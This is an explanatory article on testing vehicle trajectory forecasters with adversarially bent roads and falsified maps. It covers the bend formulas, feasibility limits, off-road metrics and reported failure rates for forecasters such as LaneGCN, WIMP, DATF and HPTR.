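# Adversarial road shapes and falsified maps as tests of vehicle trajectory forecasters

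## What does a vehicle forecaster use the map for, and when has it failed?

A vehicle forecaster is a neural network that predicts where a nearby vehicle will drive over the next few seconds. In a self-driving car, perception software detects and tracks the surrounding road users, the forecaster extends their tracks into the future, and planning software picks a route that avoids their predicted paths. Most modern forecasters use a map as well as recent motion, because a driver's options depend on where the lanes go. Researchers have attacked this map input either by bending the road itself into an unfamiliar but drivable shape or by leaving the road unchanged and corrupting the map.

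### The task

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, write the task as

z = g(h, S, a)

where g is the forecaster and z the predicted path. The history h holds the vehicle's observed positions, S is the map, and a describes the surrounding vehicles. In the dataset they used, h covers two seconds and z the following three, at ten positions per second, so 20 points go in and 30 come out.

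A vehicle nearing a junction may turn or carry on, and its last two seconds of motion may not show which it will do. Forecasters therefore output several alternative paths, called modes, often six of them and usually with a probability attached to each. They are commonly trained with a "winner takes all" method, which, as Rahimi and Alahi (2024) point out in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, corrects only the mode that came closest to the recorded future. The other modes get no correction from that example, even if they leave the road.

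The map S is usually a high-definition (HD) map, which stores lane centrelines as chains of short straight segments, the links from each lane to the next, and the drivable area. "Off-road" means outside the drivable area. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) defines this area as anywhere a vehicle could physically drive, legally or not, so it can include the shoulder.

Four public datasets of recorded traffic recur in forecasting research:

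- Argoverse, from Chang and colleagues, has 324,557 five-second sequences from Pittsburgh and Miami, with two seconds of history and three to predict.
- Argoverse 2, from Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, has 250,000 eleven-second scenarios from six US cities, with five seconds of history and six to predict.
- nuScenes, from Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, has 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore.
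- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, has over 100,000 twenty-second scenes from six US cities and sets an eight-second forecast.

These datasets are large but cover few places. *CAMNet* (2025) notes that Argoverse 2 covers a single country, where roundabouts are rarer than in European cities. The original Argoverse separates its test streets from its training streets, but both come from the same two cities. A good benchmark score is therefore much stronger evidence of how a forecaster will perform on new streets in the same cities than on road shapes those cities lack.

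### How the map reaches the prediction

Zheng, Ying and colleagues, in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, divide forecasters by how they encode the map.

Some forecasters take the map as an image, drawn from above as a stack of black-and-white layers, one for each type of feature, such as drivable area or crosswalks. For each vehicle, the forecaster crops the map to the area around it and rotates this patch to match the vehicle's heading. A convolutional network then compresses the patch into a list of numbers. The forecaster joins this list to the numbers that summarise the vehicle's motion, and a final network, the decoder, turns the combined list into paths. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, two widely used forecasters, handle the map this way.

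Others keep the lanes as coordinates. LaPred treats each lane as a sequence of evenly spaced points, summarises each sequence, and merges the summary with features of the traffic nearby. PGP builds a lane graph, in which each node is a short piece of centreline with its position, its direction and two yes-or-no flags for stop lines and crosswalks. Many recent forecasters combine lanes and vehicles by attention, a weighted sum. In the notation of Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, the summary of vehicle i becomes

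h′ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

where hⱼ is the summary of map element j and the weight αᵢⱼ sets how much that element counts for the vehicle. (These h's are internal summaries, not the history.) Training sets the weights. Nothing in the arithmetic forces the lane ahead to get a large one, so a network can receive a complete map and still let it affect the forecast very little.

Rahimi and Alahi describe a general move from map images to coordinates. Images take more memory and computation, cover a limited field of view, and require the network to recover positions that the map already held as numbers. The choice of format hardly matters for bending a road, since the same formula can move pixels or lane points, but it matters more for corrupting a map, because an attacker alters pixels in an image and shifts lane points in coordinate data.

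The map seems to help a forecaster much less once the forecaster also accounts for other traffic, presumably because moving vehicles show where the lanes run. Ettinger and colleagues measured the map's contribution by adding inputs one at a time to a simple recurrent network on the Waymo data. With motion history alone, the best of six predicted vehicle paths was on average 2.63 metres from the true one. Adding the lanes cut that error to 1.54 metres. Modelling the interactions between road users, without the lanes, cut it to 1.67 metres, and adding the lanes to that model reduced it to 1.36 metres.

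Some simple forecasters were less accurate with a map. When Chang and colleagues allowed one prediction per vehicle, giving a recurrent network the lane centrelines raised its error at the end of the path from 4.97 to 6.45 metres. The share of its paths that stayed on the drivable area also rose, from 93% to 98%, so accuracy and staying on the road need to be measured separately. Wilson and colleagues found the same loss of accuracy with similar baselines on Argoverse 2. These baselines use the map crudely, by predicting along a centreline, and better designs do benefit from it.

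### Scoring one forecast

In an invented example, a road bends left, but a forecaster predicts five points that run almost straight on. Their distances from the vehicle's true positions are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 metres. The last two points are off the road, 1 and 4 metres beyond its edge. The forecaster gives this path a probability of 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 to a second path that follows the bend, stays on the road, and has errors of 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 metre.

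The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true points, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point. The prefix "min" means that only the best mode counts. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the predicted endpoint is farther from the true one than a set threshold, usually 2 metres.

Three further measures cover predictions that leave the road. Bahari and colleagues define the hard off-road rate (HOR) as the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point is off the road, and the soft off-road rate (SOR) as the percentage of predicted points off the road, averaged over scenes. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) defines the off-road probability (ORP) as the sum of the probabilities of all modes with at least one off-road point.

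| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADE, likelier mode | (0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 6) / 5 | 2 m |
| FDE, likelier mode | last point | 6 m |
| minADE and minFDE | second mode is best | 0.3 m and 1 m |
| Miss rate, likelier mode | 6 m is over 2 m | 100% |
| Miss rate, best mode | 1 m is under 2 m | 0% |
| HOR, likelier mode | one scene of one | 100% |
| SOR, likelier mode | two points of five | 40% |
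| ORP | probability of the straight mode | 70% |

The same forecast is 100%, 40% or 70% off-road, depending on the measure. Bahari and colleagues scored the forecaster LaneGCN on its most probable mode. Two others, DATF and WIMP, give no probabilities, so for those they scored the mode closest to the true path. In the invented case, that rule would select the second mode and reduce both HOR and SOR to zero.

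Other papers define off-road measures differently. Chang and colleagues use drivable area compliance, the share of modes that never leave the drivable area, which is 50% here. Wang and colleagues give a formula under the same name that checks only endpoints, so a path that cuts across a corner and rejoins the road would pass. Rahimi and Alahi's "Offroad" measure sums how far the points lie beyond the road edge and averages over the modes, so it is not a percentage. It gives (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 here if the safety margin in their formula is zero. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) words its definition of "off-road rate" more like ORP than HOR. Forecast length also affects these measures, since a six-second path has more chances to leave the road than a three-second one.

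Off-road rates from different papers can be compared safely only when the measure, the choice of mode and the length of the forecast all match. Comparing displacement measures requires some of the same care. Chang and colleagues compute minADE on the mode with the best endpoint, while Rahimi and Alahi take the smallest average error over all modes. The Waymo miss rate uses thresholds that increase with the vehicle's speed and the forecast time.

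### Why leaving the road counts as failure

ADE, FDE and the miss rate all need a true future, which a bent road lacks because nobody ever drove it. An off-road check needs only the predicted points and the outline of the drivable area, so it works on any road that a researcher can draw. Researchers can still compute displacement errors by using a pseudo-label, an artificial "true" path. Hallgarten and colleagues make one by bending the recorded future in the same way as the road and slowing it down where the curve requires. This assumes that the driver would have taken the new bend in just that way.

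Checking for off-road predictions also produces few false alarms, so a high off-road rate is hard to dismiss. Bahari and colleagues measured an SOR of at most 1% on unmodified Argoverse scenes for every forecaster they tried, and they traced more than 90% of those cases to mistakes in the dataset's drivable-area maps.

A low off-road rate is much less informative than a high one. A forecaster that predicted every vehicle would stop immediately would never predict a path off the road. A path down the wrong side of the road also stays inside the drivable area, so Rahimi and Alahi add a measure that compares a path's direction with that of the lanes. Bahari and colleagues show a forecast that stays on the road but makes an implausibly sudden lane change. They also tried using collisions with other road users, which an off-road rate does not count, as the criterion for failure, and got 0.55%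 on the original scenes and 1.68% on the modified ones.

Hallgarten and colleagues' results show a real example of the same weakness. One of their baselines moves the vehicle along its lane at a few fixed accelerations. On ordinary Argoverse scenes its ORP was 0.1%, better than LaneGCN's 0.7%, but its minADE was worse, at 2.41 metres against LaneGCN's 0.645. Off-road rates are best used only to detect failure, because a low rate does not show that a forecast is good.

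### Altered roads and falsified maps

The two attacks on the map input differ in what the right answer is.

An altered-road test adds a bend to the road in a recorded scene to check whether the forecaster uses the map at all. The map describes the new road correctly, so the right prediction changes with it, and a forecaster whose output stays the same has failed. Bahari and colleagues' scene attack is a test of this kind, and it searches for a feasible bend that sends the forecast off the road. The bend represents a road that the forecaster might meet in another city, so the test doesn't assume an attacker.

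A falsified map no longer matches the real road. The road itself has not changed, so the correct prediction stays the same, and a forecaster fails if its prediction changes. Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who can access the server from which the car downloads its maps and makes changes too small to notice. Because the vehicle's actual future path is recorded, they can measure the attack's success directly as the increase in ADE and FDE. This increase shows how much less accurate a forecaster becomes when it relies on a wrong map.

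Other attacks leave the map alone and change the motion of the target vehicle or its neighbours instead.

The two map tests require opposite behavior from a forecaster. One that ignores the map is unaffected by a falsified map, but it will predict a straight path where an altered road turns. One that always follows the mapped lanes will handle altered roads, but it will also follow a false map. "Robust" is therefore ambiguous when applied to a forecaster. Hagenus and colleagues describe robustness as consistent output under slight changes to the input. That definition suits falsified maps, but on an altered road a forecaster fails because its output stays the same.

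In principle, the forecaster can receive identical inputs in the two cases. Suppose the history is straight and the map shows a bend ahead. The vehicle will turn if the road really bends, and go straight on if someone has tampered with the map. In z = g(h, S, a), only h and a can contain evidence against S, and a vehicle that has not yet reached the bend provides none. In practice, the two cases differ in the size of the change, since the altered roads have pronounced curves and Zheng and colleagues keep their map changes small. But a repair that makes a forecaster follow the map more closely could also make it more vulnerable to a false map.

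## How is a recorded road bent into a test?

Bahari and colleagues presented the scene attack at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2022. For each recorded scene, the attack tries dozens of bends in the road ahead and keeps the one that puts the largest share of the predicted path off the road. The attack is black-box, meaning it uses only the forecaster's output and not its gradients, so it works on any forecaster that accepts a map.

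### Moving the road

The attack first shifts and rotates the scene so that the vehicle sits at the origin, facing along the x-axis. The history then lies behind the vehicle, at negative x, and the road it is about to drive lies ahead, at positive x. Each map point s = (s_x, s_y) moves to

s̃ = (s_x, s_y + f(s_x − b))

The function f sets how far the road moves sideways at each distance ahead, and the border b sets where the bend begins. Because f is zero for negative inputs, the road stays unchanged behind the vehicle and for the first b metres ahead of it. Bahari and colleagues used b = 5 m in all their experiments. With that border, a lane point 20 m ahead is 15 m past the start of the bend, so if f(15) is 5 m, a point 3 m to the left moves to 8 m to the left. Once every point has moved, the attack returns the scene to its original position and orientation.

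Bahari and colleagues apply the road's shift to all the recorded tracks, because otherwise the surrounding vehicles would appear to drive off the road. A neighbour 20 m ahead stays in its lane and its track follows the new bend, so the forecaster may see evidence of the bend in the traffic as well as in the map. The target vehicle's history ends 5 m before the border where the shift begins, so it keeps its shape and gives no evidence of the bend.

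Scoring the forecast takes little extra work. A point (x, y) is on the new road exactly when (x, y − f(x − b)) was on the old one, so a researcher can shift each predicted point back by f(x − b) and look it up in the original drivable-area map.

### The three bends

Bahari and colleagues use three versions of f. In the formulas below, u = s_x − b is the distance past the border, and f is zero wherever u is negative.

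The smooth turn is a single curve followed by a straight:

f(u) = α₂ · u^α₃, for 0 ≤ u ≤ α₁

f(u) = f(α₁) + (u − α₁) · f′(α₁), for u > α₁

Here α₁ is the length of the curve, and α₂ and α₃ set its sharpness. After α₁ metres, the road continues in a straight line with slope f′(α₁). Reversing the sign of f turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one.

The double turn subtracts a delayed copy of the smooth turn:

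f(u) = f_smooth(u) − f_smooth(u − β₂)

The delay β₂ is the distance between the starts of the two curves, and the other parameters are those of the smooth turn. Once both curves are complete, their slopes cancel, so the road runs parallel to its original course but offset from it.

The ripple road is a wave:

f(u) = γ₁ · (1 − cos(2πγ₂u))

It swings between 0 and 2γ₁ metres to the side and repeats every 1/γ₂ metres.

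### Keeping the bend drivable

A vehicle recorded at 60 km/h on a straight road might be unable to take a sharp bend at that speed. In that case, a forecast that it leaves the road would arguably be correct. The attack therefore limits the vehicle's speed.

A vehicle moving at speed v around a curve of radius R needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. The tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two equal gives the highest feasible speed:

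v_max = √(μgR)

Bahari and colleagues set μ to 0.7, which allows a sideways acceleration of about 6.9 m/s². They take R to be the tightest radius anywhere on the generated road. If the vehicle's recorded speed exceeds v_max, they scale its history down. With a limit of 9.3 m/s, for example, the two-second history of a vehicle recorded at 14 m/s would shrink from 28 m to about 19 m. The vehicle then looks as if it had been driving slowly all along rather than braking for a bend.

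This simple model of driving treats the road as flat and the vehicle as a point, with the same grip everywhere. *TerrainForge* (2026), a later method for editing recorded roads, runs each change through a simulation of a four-wheeled vehicle, so that crests, speed humps and icy patches alter how the vehicle moves. The scene attack has no such simulation, although lowering μ would crudely represent a slippery surface. Since v_max is proportional to the square root of μ, halving the friction would cut the permitted speed by about 30%.

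### One bend in numbers

Bahari and colleagues illustrate the smooth turn with α = (10, 0.002, 3) and b = 5 m. I calculated the figures below from those parameters, for a road that was straight before the attack.

In the curve, the road shifts left by f(u) = 0.002u³ metres, where u is the distance into the bend in metres. The curve ends at 10 m, where the road has shifted 0.002 × 10³ = 2 m and has a slope of 0.006 × 10² = 0.6, an angle of about 31 degrees. The road then continues straight in that direction.

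The speed limit depends on the tightest radius. A curve y = f(u) has curvature

κ = |f″| / (1 + f′²)^(3/2)

and its radius is R = 1/κ. With f′ = 0.006u² and f″ = 0.012u, the curvature peaks about 8.6 m into the bend at 0.079 per metre, so R is about 12.7 m. The permitted speed is √(0.7 × 9.81 × 12.7), or about 9.3 m/s (34 km/h).

If the forecaster ignores the bend and predicts that the vehicle will drive straight on for three seconds at that speed, the predicted endpoint is 28 m ahead, 23 m past the border. At that distance, the road has moved 2 m to the left over the curve and another 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 m along the straight that follows, for a total of 9.8 m. The predicted endpoint is therefore about 10 m to the side of the road's centre, or 8.4 m measured at right angles to the new lane.

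The same calculation for the other published examples gives quite different tests:

| Bend | Parameters | Sideways shift | Tightest radius | Speed limit | Gap after 3 s straight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn | α = (10, 0.002, 3) | grows by 0.6 m per metre after the curve | 12.7 m | 9.3 m/s | 9.8 m |
| Double turn | β = (10, 0.002, 3, 10) | levels off at 6 m | 8.3 m | 7.6 m/s | 5.7 m |
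| Ripple road | γ = (6, 0.017) | swings between 0 and 12 m every 59 m | 14.6 m | 10.0 m/s | 11.4 m |

Both curves of the double turn use the smooth turn's parameters, but the double turn is the tightest of the three roads because its second curve is sharpest just as the road returns to its original direction. On the ripple road, a vehicle at the permitted speed covers 25 m of the wave in three seconds and never reaches the first crest, so within the forecast the road only swings left and begins to straighten.

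Sideways shifting also distorts the lanes. Both edges of a lane move by the same amount, so the gap between them along the y-axis stays the same. But the lane now runs at an angle, and its width measured across its own direction shrinks by a factor of

1 / √(1 + f′²) = 1 / √1.36 ≈ 0.86

A 3.5 m lane becomes 3.0 m wide, and distances along it stretch by the inverse factor, about 1.17. A neighbouring vehicle already on the sloping part appears to drive 17% faster than it did, unless the attack slows it. Every lane also gets the same curve, whereas on a real bend the inside lane curves more tightly than the outside one.

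The curvature also jumps at the end of the smooth turn, where the radius is 13.2 m just before the road becomes straight. A driver following the centreline exactly at 9.3 m/s would have to straighten the wheel instantly, as the required sideways acceleration dropped from 6.6 m/s² to zero. Bahari and colleagues point out that their function is continuously differentiable, so the road's direction has no kinks, but its curvature can still change abruptly. The ripple road has a similar jump at its start, from straight to a radius of 14.6 m.

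Neither distortion seems large enough to explain a forecast that goes straight on. A real driver could spread the change in steering over a few metres by drifting slightly within the lane. The narrowing brings the edge of the road a little closer. If the edge is 3 m to the right of the vehicle and the forecast fails to follow the example bend, 13 of the 30 predicted points are off the road, compared with 12 on a bend that kept its full width. Bahari and colleagues also tested directly whether the roads can be driven, using a rule-based lane follower.

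### Searching for the worst bend

For each candidate road, the attack computes m, the share of predicted points that are off the road, and turns it into a loss:

l = (1 − m)²

The loss is 1 when the whole forecast stays on the road and 0 when all of it is off the road. The attack searches for the bend with the lowest loss. Squaring doesn't change which bend that is, because 1 − m is never negative.

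In the example above, 13 off-road points out of 30 give m = 0.43 and a loss of 0.32. The mirror-image bend can score differently for the same forecasting mistake. In right-hand traffic, a vehicle that fails to follow a right-hand bend drifts across the oncoming lane before it leaves the drivable area. If the left edge is 6 m away, only 7 points are off the road, and the loss is 0.59. Part of any difference between left and right bends may therefore come from the scoring.

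The full procedure, which Bahari and colleagues set out as pseudo-code in their supplement, is a loop:

1. Set the best loss so far to 1.
2. Choose one of the three functions and its parameters, and bend the scene.
3. Slow the vehicles if the new road requires it.
4. Run the forecaster on the slowed history, the bent map and the bent surrounding tracks.
5. Compute the loss, and keep the scene if its loss is the lowest yet.
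6. Repeat from step 2, for 60 rounds in all.

The printed pseudo-code omits the line that updates the best loss, but the text makes clear that the attack keeps the scene with the lowest loss. If none of the 60 bends pushes any point off the road, the loss never falls below 1 and the attack has failed on that scene. Some scenes are almost impossible to turn into failures. For example, a vehicle moving slower than about 1.7 m/s would not reach the border within three seconds.

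Since m counts points against a map that is either "road" or "not road", a tiny change to a bend usually leaves the loss exactly where it was. That rules out following a gradient. Bahari and colleagues instead compared four search methods that need only the value of the loss, using the forecaster LaneGCN:

| Search method | SOR | HOR | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 13% | 40% | 17.5 |
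| Genetic algorithm | 14% | 45% | 25.0 |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) | 14% | 45% | 12.1 |
| Brute force | 23% | 66% | 4.2 |

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the loss from the bends tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates the best bends. TPE compares the parameter values that have worked well with those that have not, and samples more of the ones that worked. Brute force tries every bend on a fixed list. It found more failures than any of the other methods, in about a third of their time or less.

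Bahari and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space and the large amount of computation that the three more sophisticated methods needed. Those methods searched a continuous range of parameters, while brute force tried only a small set of discrete values.

The loss probably also made the search harder. With 30 predicted points, it can take only 31 values, and it is exactly 1 for every bend the forecaster handles, so it gives no direction to a search that starts among gentle bends. A fixed list that includes the sharpest bends avoids this problem, because sharp bends cause most of the failures. It also lets a researcher apply the same bend to many scenes at once, which may explain some of the time saved.

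Bahari and colleagues measure the strength of a bend by its "transformation power", which is 3,000 × α₂ for the smooth turn, 3,000 times the matching parameter for the double turn, and γ₁ for the ripple road. The published examples all have a power of 6, and the full setting goes up to 9. With the other parameters fixed, a smooth turn of power 1 bends the road by 6 degrees, with a tightest radius of 51 m. At power 9, the road turns by 42 degrees, the tightest radius falls to 10.4 m, and the speed limit falls to 8.4 m/s.

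*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on 100 scenes from Argoverse 2, applying each of the three bends 18 times at varying power. That makes 54 candidates per scene, close to the original 60. The 18 could be nine power levels in each of two directions.

### What "worst case" means here

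It is tempting to call the surviving scene the worst case for that forecaster. It is really the worst of about 60 attempts.

The other three search methods reached an HOR of 40–45%, compared with 66% for brute force. If their continuous ranges covered the same values as the brute-force list, every bend on the list was available to them, so in at least a fifth of the scenes they missed a bend that would have sent the forecast off the road. Brute force could be missing some too, because it never tries the bends that fall between its listed values. The 66% is therefore best read as a lower bound on the share of scenes in which some bend of these three shapes makes LaneGCN fail. Likewise, a forecaster that scores 0% under brute force could still fail on a bend that isn't on the list.

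The 66% is also much higher than the chance that LaneGCN fails on any one altered road, because a scene counts towards it if just one of the 60 bends causes one predicted point to fall off the road. A hypothetical forecaster that failed on exactly one of the 60 bends in every scene would have an HOR of 100% after the search, but an average failure rate of 1.7% over all the bends. Allowing more shapes can raise HOR but not lower it. LaneGCN's HOR was 62% when the search could use only ripple roads, and 66% when it could use all three shapes.

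Later papers that use the scene attack don't all keep the worst scene. Hallgarten and colleagues apply each shape to the left and to the right, and report the worse result for each shape. Rahimi and Alahi average over the shapes and strengths, which better reflects typical performance but can hide a bend that a forecaster always gets wrong. *Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) uses the bends as unfamiliar maps for a traffic generator instead of testing a forecaster. The generator places vehicles on a map and invents their paths without any history. The paper also counts a path as off-road if it strays more than 4 m from the centreline, rather than if it leaves the drivable area.

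Rahimi and Alahi, like Abouelazm and colleagues, also predict six seconds ahead instead of three, which makes the same bend a harder test. In the example above, a vehicle that continues straight for six seconds at the permitted speed ends up almost 27 m to the side of the road's centre. A result "under scene attack" therefore means little without the list of bends and the rule for combining them.

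### Image maps and merging lanes

When the map is an image, s is the position of a pixel, and the pixel keeps its colour when it moves. The lanes, crosswalks and drivable area therefore bend together. Because the shift depends only on the distance ahead, all pixels at a given distance move sideways by the same amount, and no two land in the same place except through rounding. In the example bend, everything 28 m ahead moves almost 10 m sideways, so the source map must be wide enough to fill the gap left on the other side.

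Bahari and colleagues acknowledge that three functions cannot cover all real roads, and present the method as a framework that others can extend. To demonstrate this, they added lane merging, which produced an HOR of 14%. The bends produced 66%, perhaps because a straight path leaves the road sooner when the whole road turns than when two lanes join.

Merging two lanes would need a different kind of formula, because s_y + f(s_x − b) always moves neighbouring lanes by the same amount, so they can never meet. For the same reason, none of the three bends can add a junction, remove a lane or build a roundabout. The bends change the course of the lanes and leave their connections intact, so they test a forecaster on unfamiliar curves but not on unfamiliar junctions.

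## How often do forecasters predict leaving the road?

The three forecasters that Bahari and colleagues tested in 2022 almost never predicted an off-road path on unmodified Argoverse scenes. HOR was 1% for LaneGCN and WIMP and 2% for DATF. On the worst bend that the attack found for each scene, HOR rose to 66% for LaneGCN, 63% for WIMP and 82% for DATF.

All three were among the better open-source forecasters of the time. LaneGCN, which represents the map as a graph of lanes, was one of the top methods in the 2020 Argoverse forecasting challenge. WIMP uses attention to weigh different parts of the map. DATF had the highest off-road rate of the three, even though its training loss encourages on-road predictions.

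### The 2022 results by shape

The attack can search all three shapes of bend or only one of them. The table gives the HOR for each case.

| Forecaster | Mode scored | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road | All shapes | All shapes, without trivial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | most probable | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% | 81% |
| WIMP | nearest the true path | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% | 82% |
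| DATF | nearest the true path | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

The rows are hard to compare because the mode was chosen differently across models. WIMP and DATF were scored on the predicted path nearest the true one, which can be picked only when the true path is already known. LaneGCN was not, so WIMP's three-point advantage over it means little. DATF's result is worse than it looks, because even its nearest path left the road in about four scenes out of five.

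Most failures involved more than one off-road point. In the scenes where each forecaster failed, an average of 34% of LaneGCN's predicted points were off the road, compared with 36% of WIMP's and 52% of DATF's. For LaneGCN, that is about 10 of its 30 points. If they all come at the end of the path, LaneGCN's typical failed forecast leaves the road after about two seconds and stays off it for the remaining second.

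The last column leaves out scenes that are almost impossible to turn into failures, such as those with a stationary vehicle. LaneGCN's increase from 66% to 81% suggests that these made up roughly a fifth of the data. Removing scenes that never fail should multiply every rate by the same factor. In Bahari and colleagues' results for the separate shapes, DATF's rates all rise by a factor of about 1.2, but LaneGCN's HOR on smooth turns rises from 40% to 65%, a factor of 1.6, and WIMP's rises from 46% to 80%. Something else must have changed between the two sets of results, so the smooth-turn rates are the least certain.

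Speed also affects HOR when the vehicle is moving. LaneGCN's HOR was 85% in scenes where the recorded vehicle was too fast for the new road and the attack had to slow it down.

Predicted collisions stayed comparatively rare, at 1.68% on the modified scenes. The surrounding vehicles move with the road, so a forecast that continues straight probably tends to lead away from them.

### Sharper bends and left-hand bends

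Bahari and colleagues also measured LaneGCN's HOR at five strengths of bend. It was 8% at power 1, 35% at power 3, 49% at power 5, 58% at power 7 and 66% at power 9. With the other parameters set as in the example smooth turn, those powers turn the road by about 6, 17, 27, 35 and 42 degrees.

The result at power 9 matches the 66% from the full search, so each figure probably comes from a search over all bends up to that power. If so, HOR could only rise as the maximum power increased. In a separate test that avoids this problem, Bahari and colleagues smoothly varied the bend's parameters in 100 random scenes and plotted the HOR for each setting. Sharper bends again produced more off-road predictions.

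SOR levels off sooner than HOR. SOR was 19% at power 5, 22% at power 7 and 23% at power 9. Sharp bends make more scenes fail, but they don't put a larger part of each failed path off the road. The speed limit may explain this, because a vehicle slowed for a tight bend covers less of the bend in three seconds.

In the same 100 scenes, more predictions went off-road on left-hand bends than on right-hand ones. Bahari and colleagues suggest that dataset biases could be the cause. The scoring could also produce this difference, because a forecast that misses a right-hand bend has to cross the oncoming lane before it counts as off-road.

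The effect can make HOR count a failed forecast as a success. Suppose the road's edges are 3 m to the vehicle's right and 6 m to its left, the road makes a smooth turn of power 3, and the forecast goes straight on at 10 m/s. If the road bends left, the forecast ends 2.5 m off the road. If it bends right, the same forecast ends half a metre inside the left edge, so HOR misses the mistake. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that forecasters handle right-hand bends better. Measuring the distance to the correct lane, instead of checking the edge of the road, would distinguish between the two explanations.

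### Bends chosen for another forecaster

A bend that the search found for one forecaster often makes another fail too. Bahari and colleagues stored the scenes that made each forecaster fail and ran the other two forecasters on them. The table shows the HOR.

| Scenes built against | LaneGCN | DATF | WIMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 100% | 82% | 61% |
| DATF | 44% | 100% | 46% |
| WIMP | 63% | 82% | 100% |

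The 100% entries arise because the researchers kept only scenes where the forecaster they were built against had failed. The other entries range from 44% to 82%. DATF failed equally often on scenes built against either of the other two forecasters. Scenes built against DATF made the other forecasters fail least often, perhaps because DATF failed so easily that many of these scenes were not hard for a better forecaster.

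Transfer lets a developer save one set of bent scenes and test a new forecaster on it without repeating the search. A low failure rate on scenes made for another forecaster is not very reassuring, though, because a search aimed at the new one would probably find more failures.

These results allow a rough estimate of how often a forecaster fails on a bend that wasn't chosen to make it fail. The search found a failure for DATF in 82% of scenes, and LaneGCN failed on 44% of those, or 36% of all scenes. The same calculation with the scenes built against WIMP gives 40% for LaneGCN. The two estimates are 38% and 40% for WIMP, and 52% and 54% for DATF. If both experiments used the same starting scenes, these are minimum values, because they count every discarded scene as a success. The bends are not a random sample, because each was the worst one for some forecaster.

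### What "more than 60%" means

The 2022 paper's best-known result, stated in its abstract, is that Bahari and colleagues could modify more than 60% of existing scenes so that forecasters fail. This figure is WIMP's 63%, the lowest of the three results, rounded down. The abstract refers to "current benchmarks", but the experiments used only Argoverse.

The 60% figure is the share of scenes in which at least one of about 60 bends caused a failure. Most of the failures came from bends that were not minor. At power 1, a change that a driver might hardly notice, the rate was 8%. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore do not describe the finding quite accurately when they call it fragility to minor changes in the road, with over 60% of predicted trajectories going off-road.

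The searched rate also differs from the rate on real roads. Let Fᵢₖ be 1 if the forecast for scene i leaves the road under bend k, and 0 otherwise. The search gives the average over scenes of maxₖ Fᵢₖ. The rate on real roads is the average over scenes of Σₖ pₖFᵢₖ, where pₖ is the share of real roads that have bend k. The scene attack doesn't estimate those shares. If almost all real roads resemble the original Argoverse scenes, the rate on real roads could be close to 1% even for a forecaster with a searched rate of 66%.

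Hallgarten and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much searching for a bend in each scene raises the off-road rate, because they did not pick a different bend for each scene. LaneGCN's ORP rose from 0.7% on the original scenes to 38% on single turns, 64% on double turns and 61% on ripple roads. The searched HORs for the same shapes were 40%, 60% and 62%.

ORP covers all of LaneGCN's modes, while HOR covers only the most probable one. That difference, or a difference in the bends, must be why the fixed double turn scored slightly higher than the searched one. Still, the results are close enough to suggest that the search is not the main reason for the high rates. A sharp bend is usually enough to make the forecaster predict leaving the road, even if the bend isn't tailored to the scene.

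Hallgarten and colleagues also tested MultiPath++, a forecaster that Bahari and colleagues did not use. Its ORP rose from 1.7% to between 66% and 73%, depending on the shape. For comparison, they ran a version of their fixed-acceleration baseline that does not use the map. Its ORP was 58% on single and double turns and 62% on ripple roads. LaneGCN did clearly better than this baseline on single turns but no better on the other two shapes, and MultiPath++ did worse on all three. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, because one of its modes brakes hard and may stop before the road has moved far.

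In most scenes, none of a forecaster's six paths can have followed the new road closely, so a high ORP is probably not the result of the forecaster giving a good path a low probability. Measured against the pseudo-labels, the average error of LaneGCN's best mode rose from 0.65 m to between 2.1 and 3.1 m, and that of MultiPath++ rose from 0.77 m to between 2.6 and 3.5 m. The share of scenes in which LaneGCN's most probable endpoint was more than 2 m from the pseudo-label also rose, from 49% to about 95%.

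### Later forecasters and traffic generators

In 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues ran the attack on HPTR, a forecaster built on attention between lanes and vehicles. On 100 scenes from Argoverse 2, the attack raised HPTR's HOR from 1.5% to 29.5% on smooth turns, 51.5% on double turns, 61% on ripple roads and 66% for all shapes together. The overall figure is higher than the result for any single shape, so it must be a worst case rather than an average of the three, which would be about 47%.

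HPTR and LaneGCN both score 66%, but this is a coincidence. HPTR had to predict six seconds instead of three, which is harder. Its figure also seems to count paths instead of scenes. Abouelazm and colleagues describe it as 66% of trajectories, and a variant of HPTR in the same comparison scored 0.1667% on the original roads, which is one path in 600, and 100 scenes with six paths each would give 600 paths. With only 100 scenes, a rate of 66% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points in either direction. The result does show that the problem was not confined to the forecasters of 2020, but it can't show whether HPTR is better or worse than LaneGCN.

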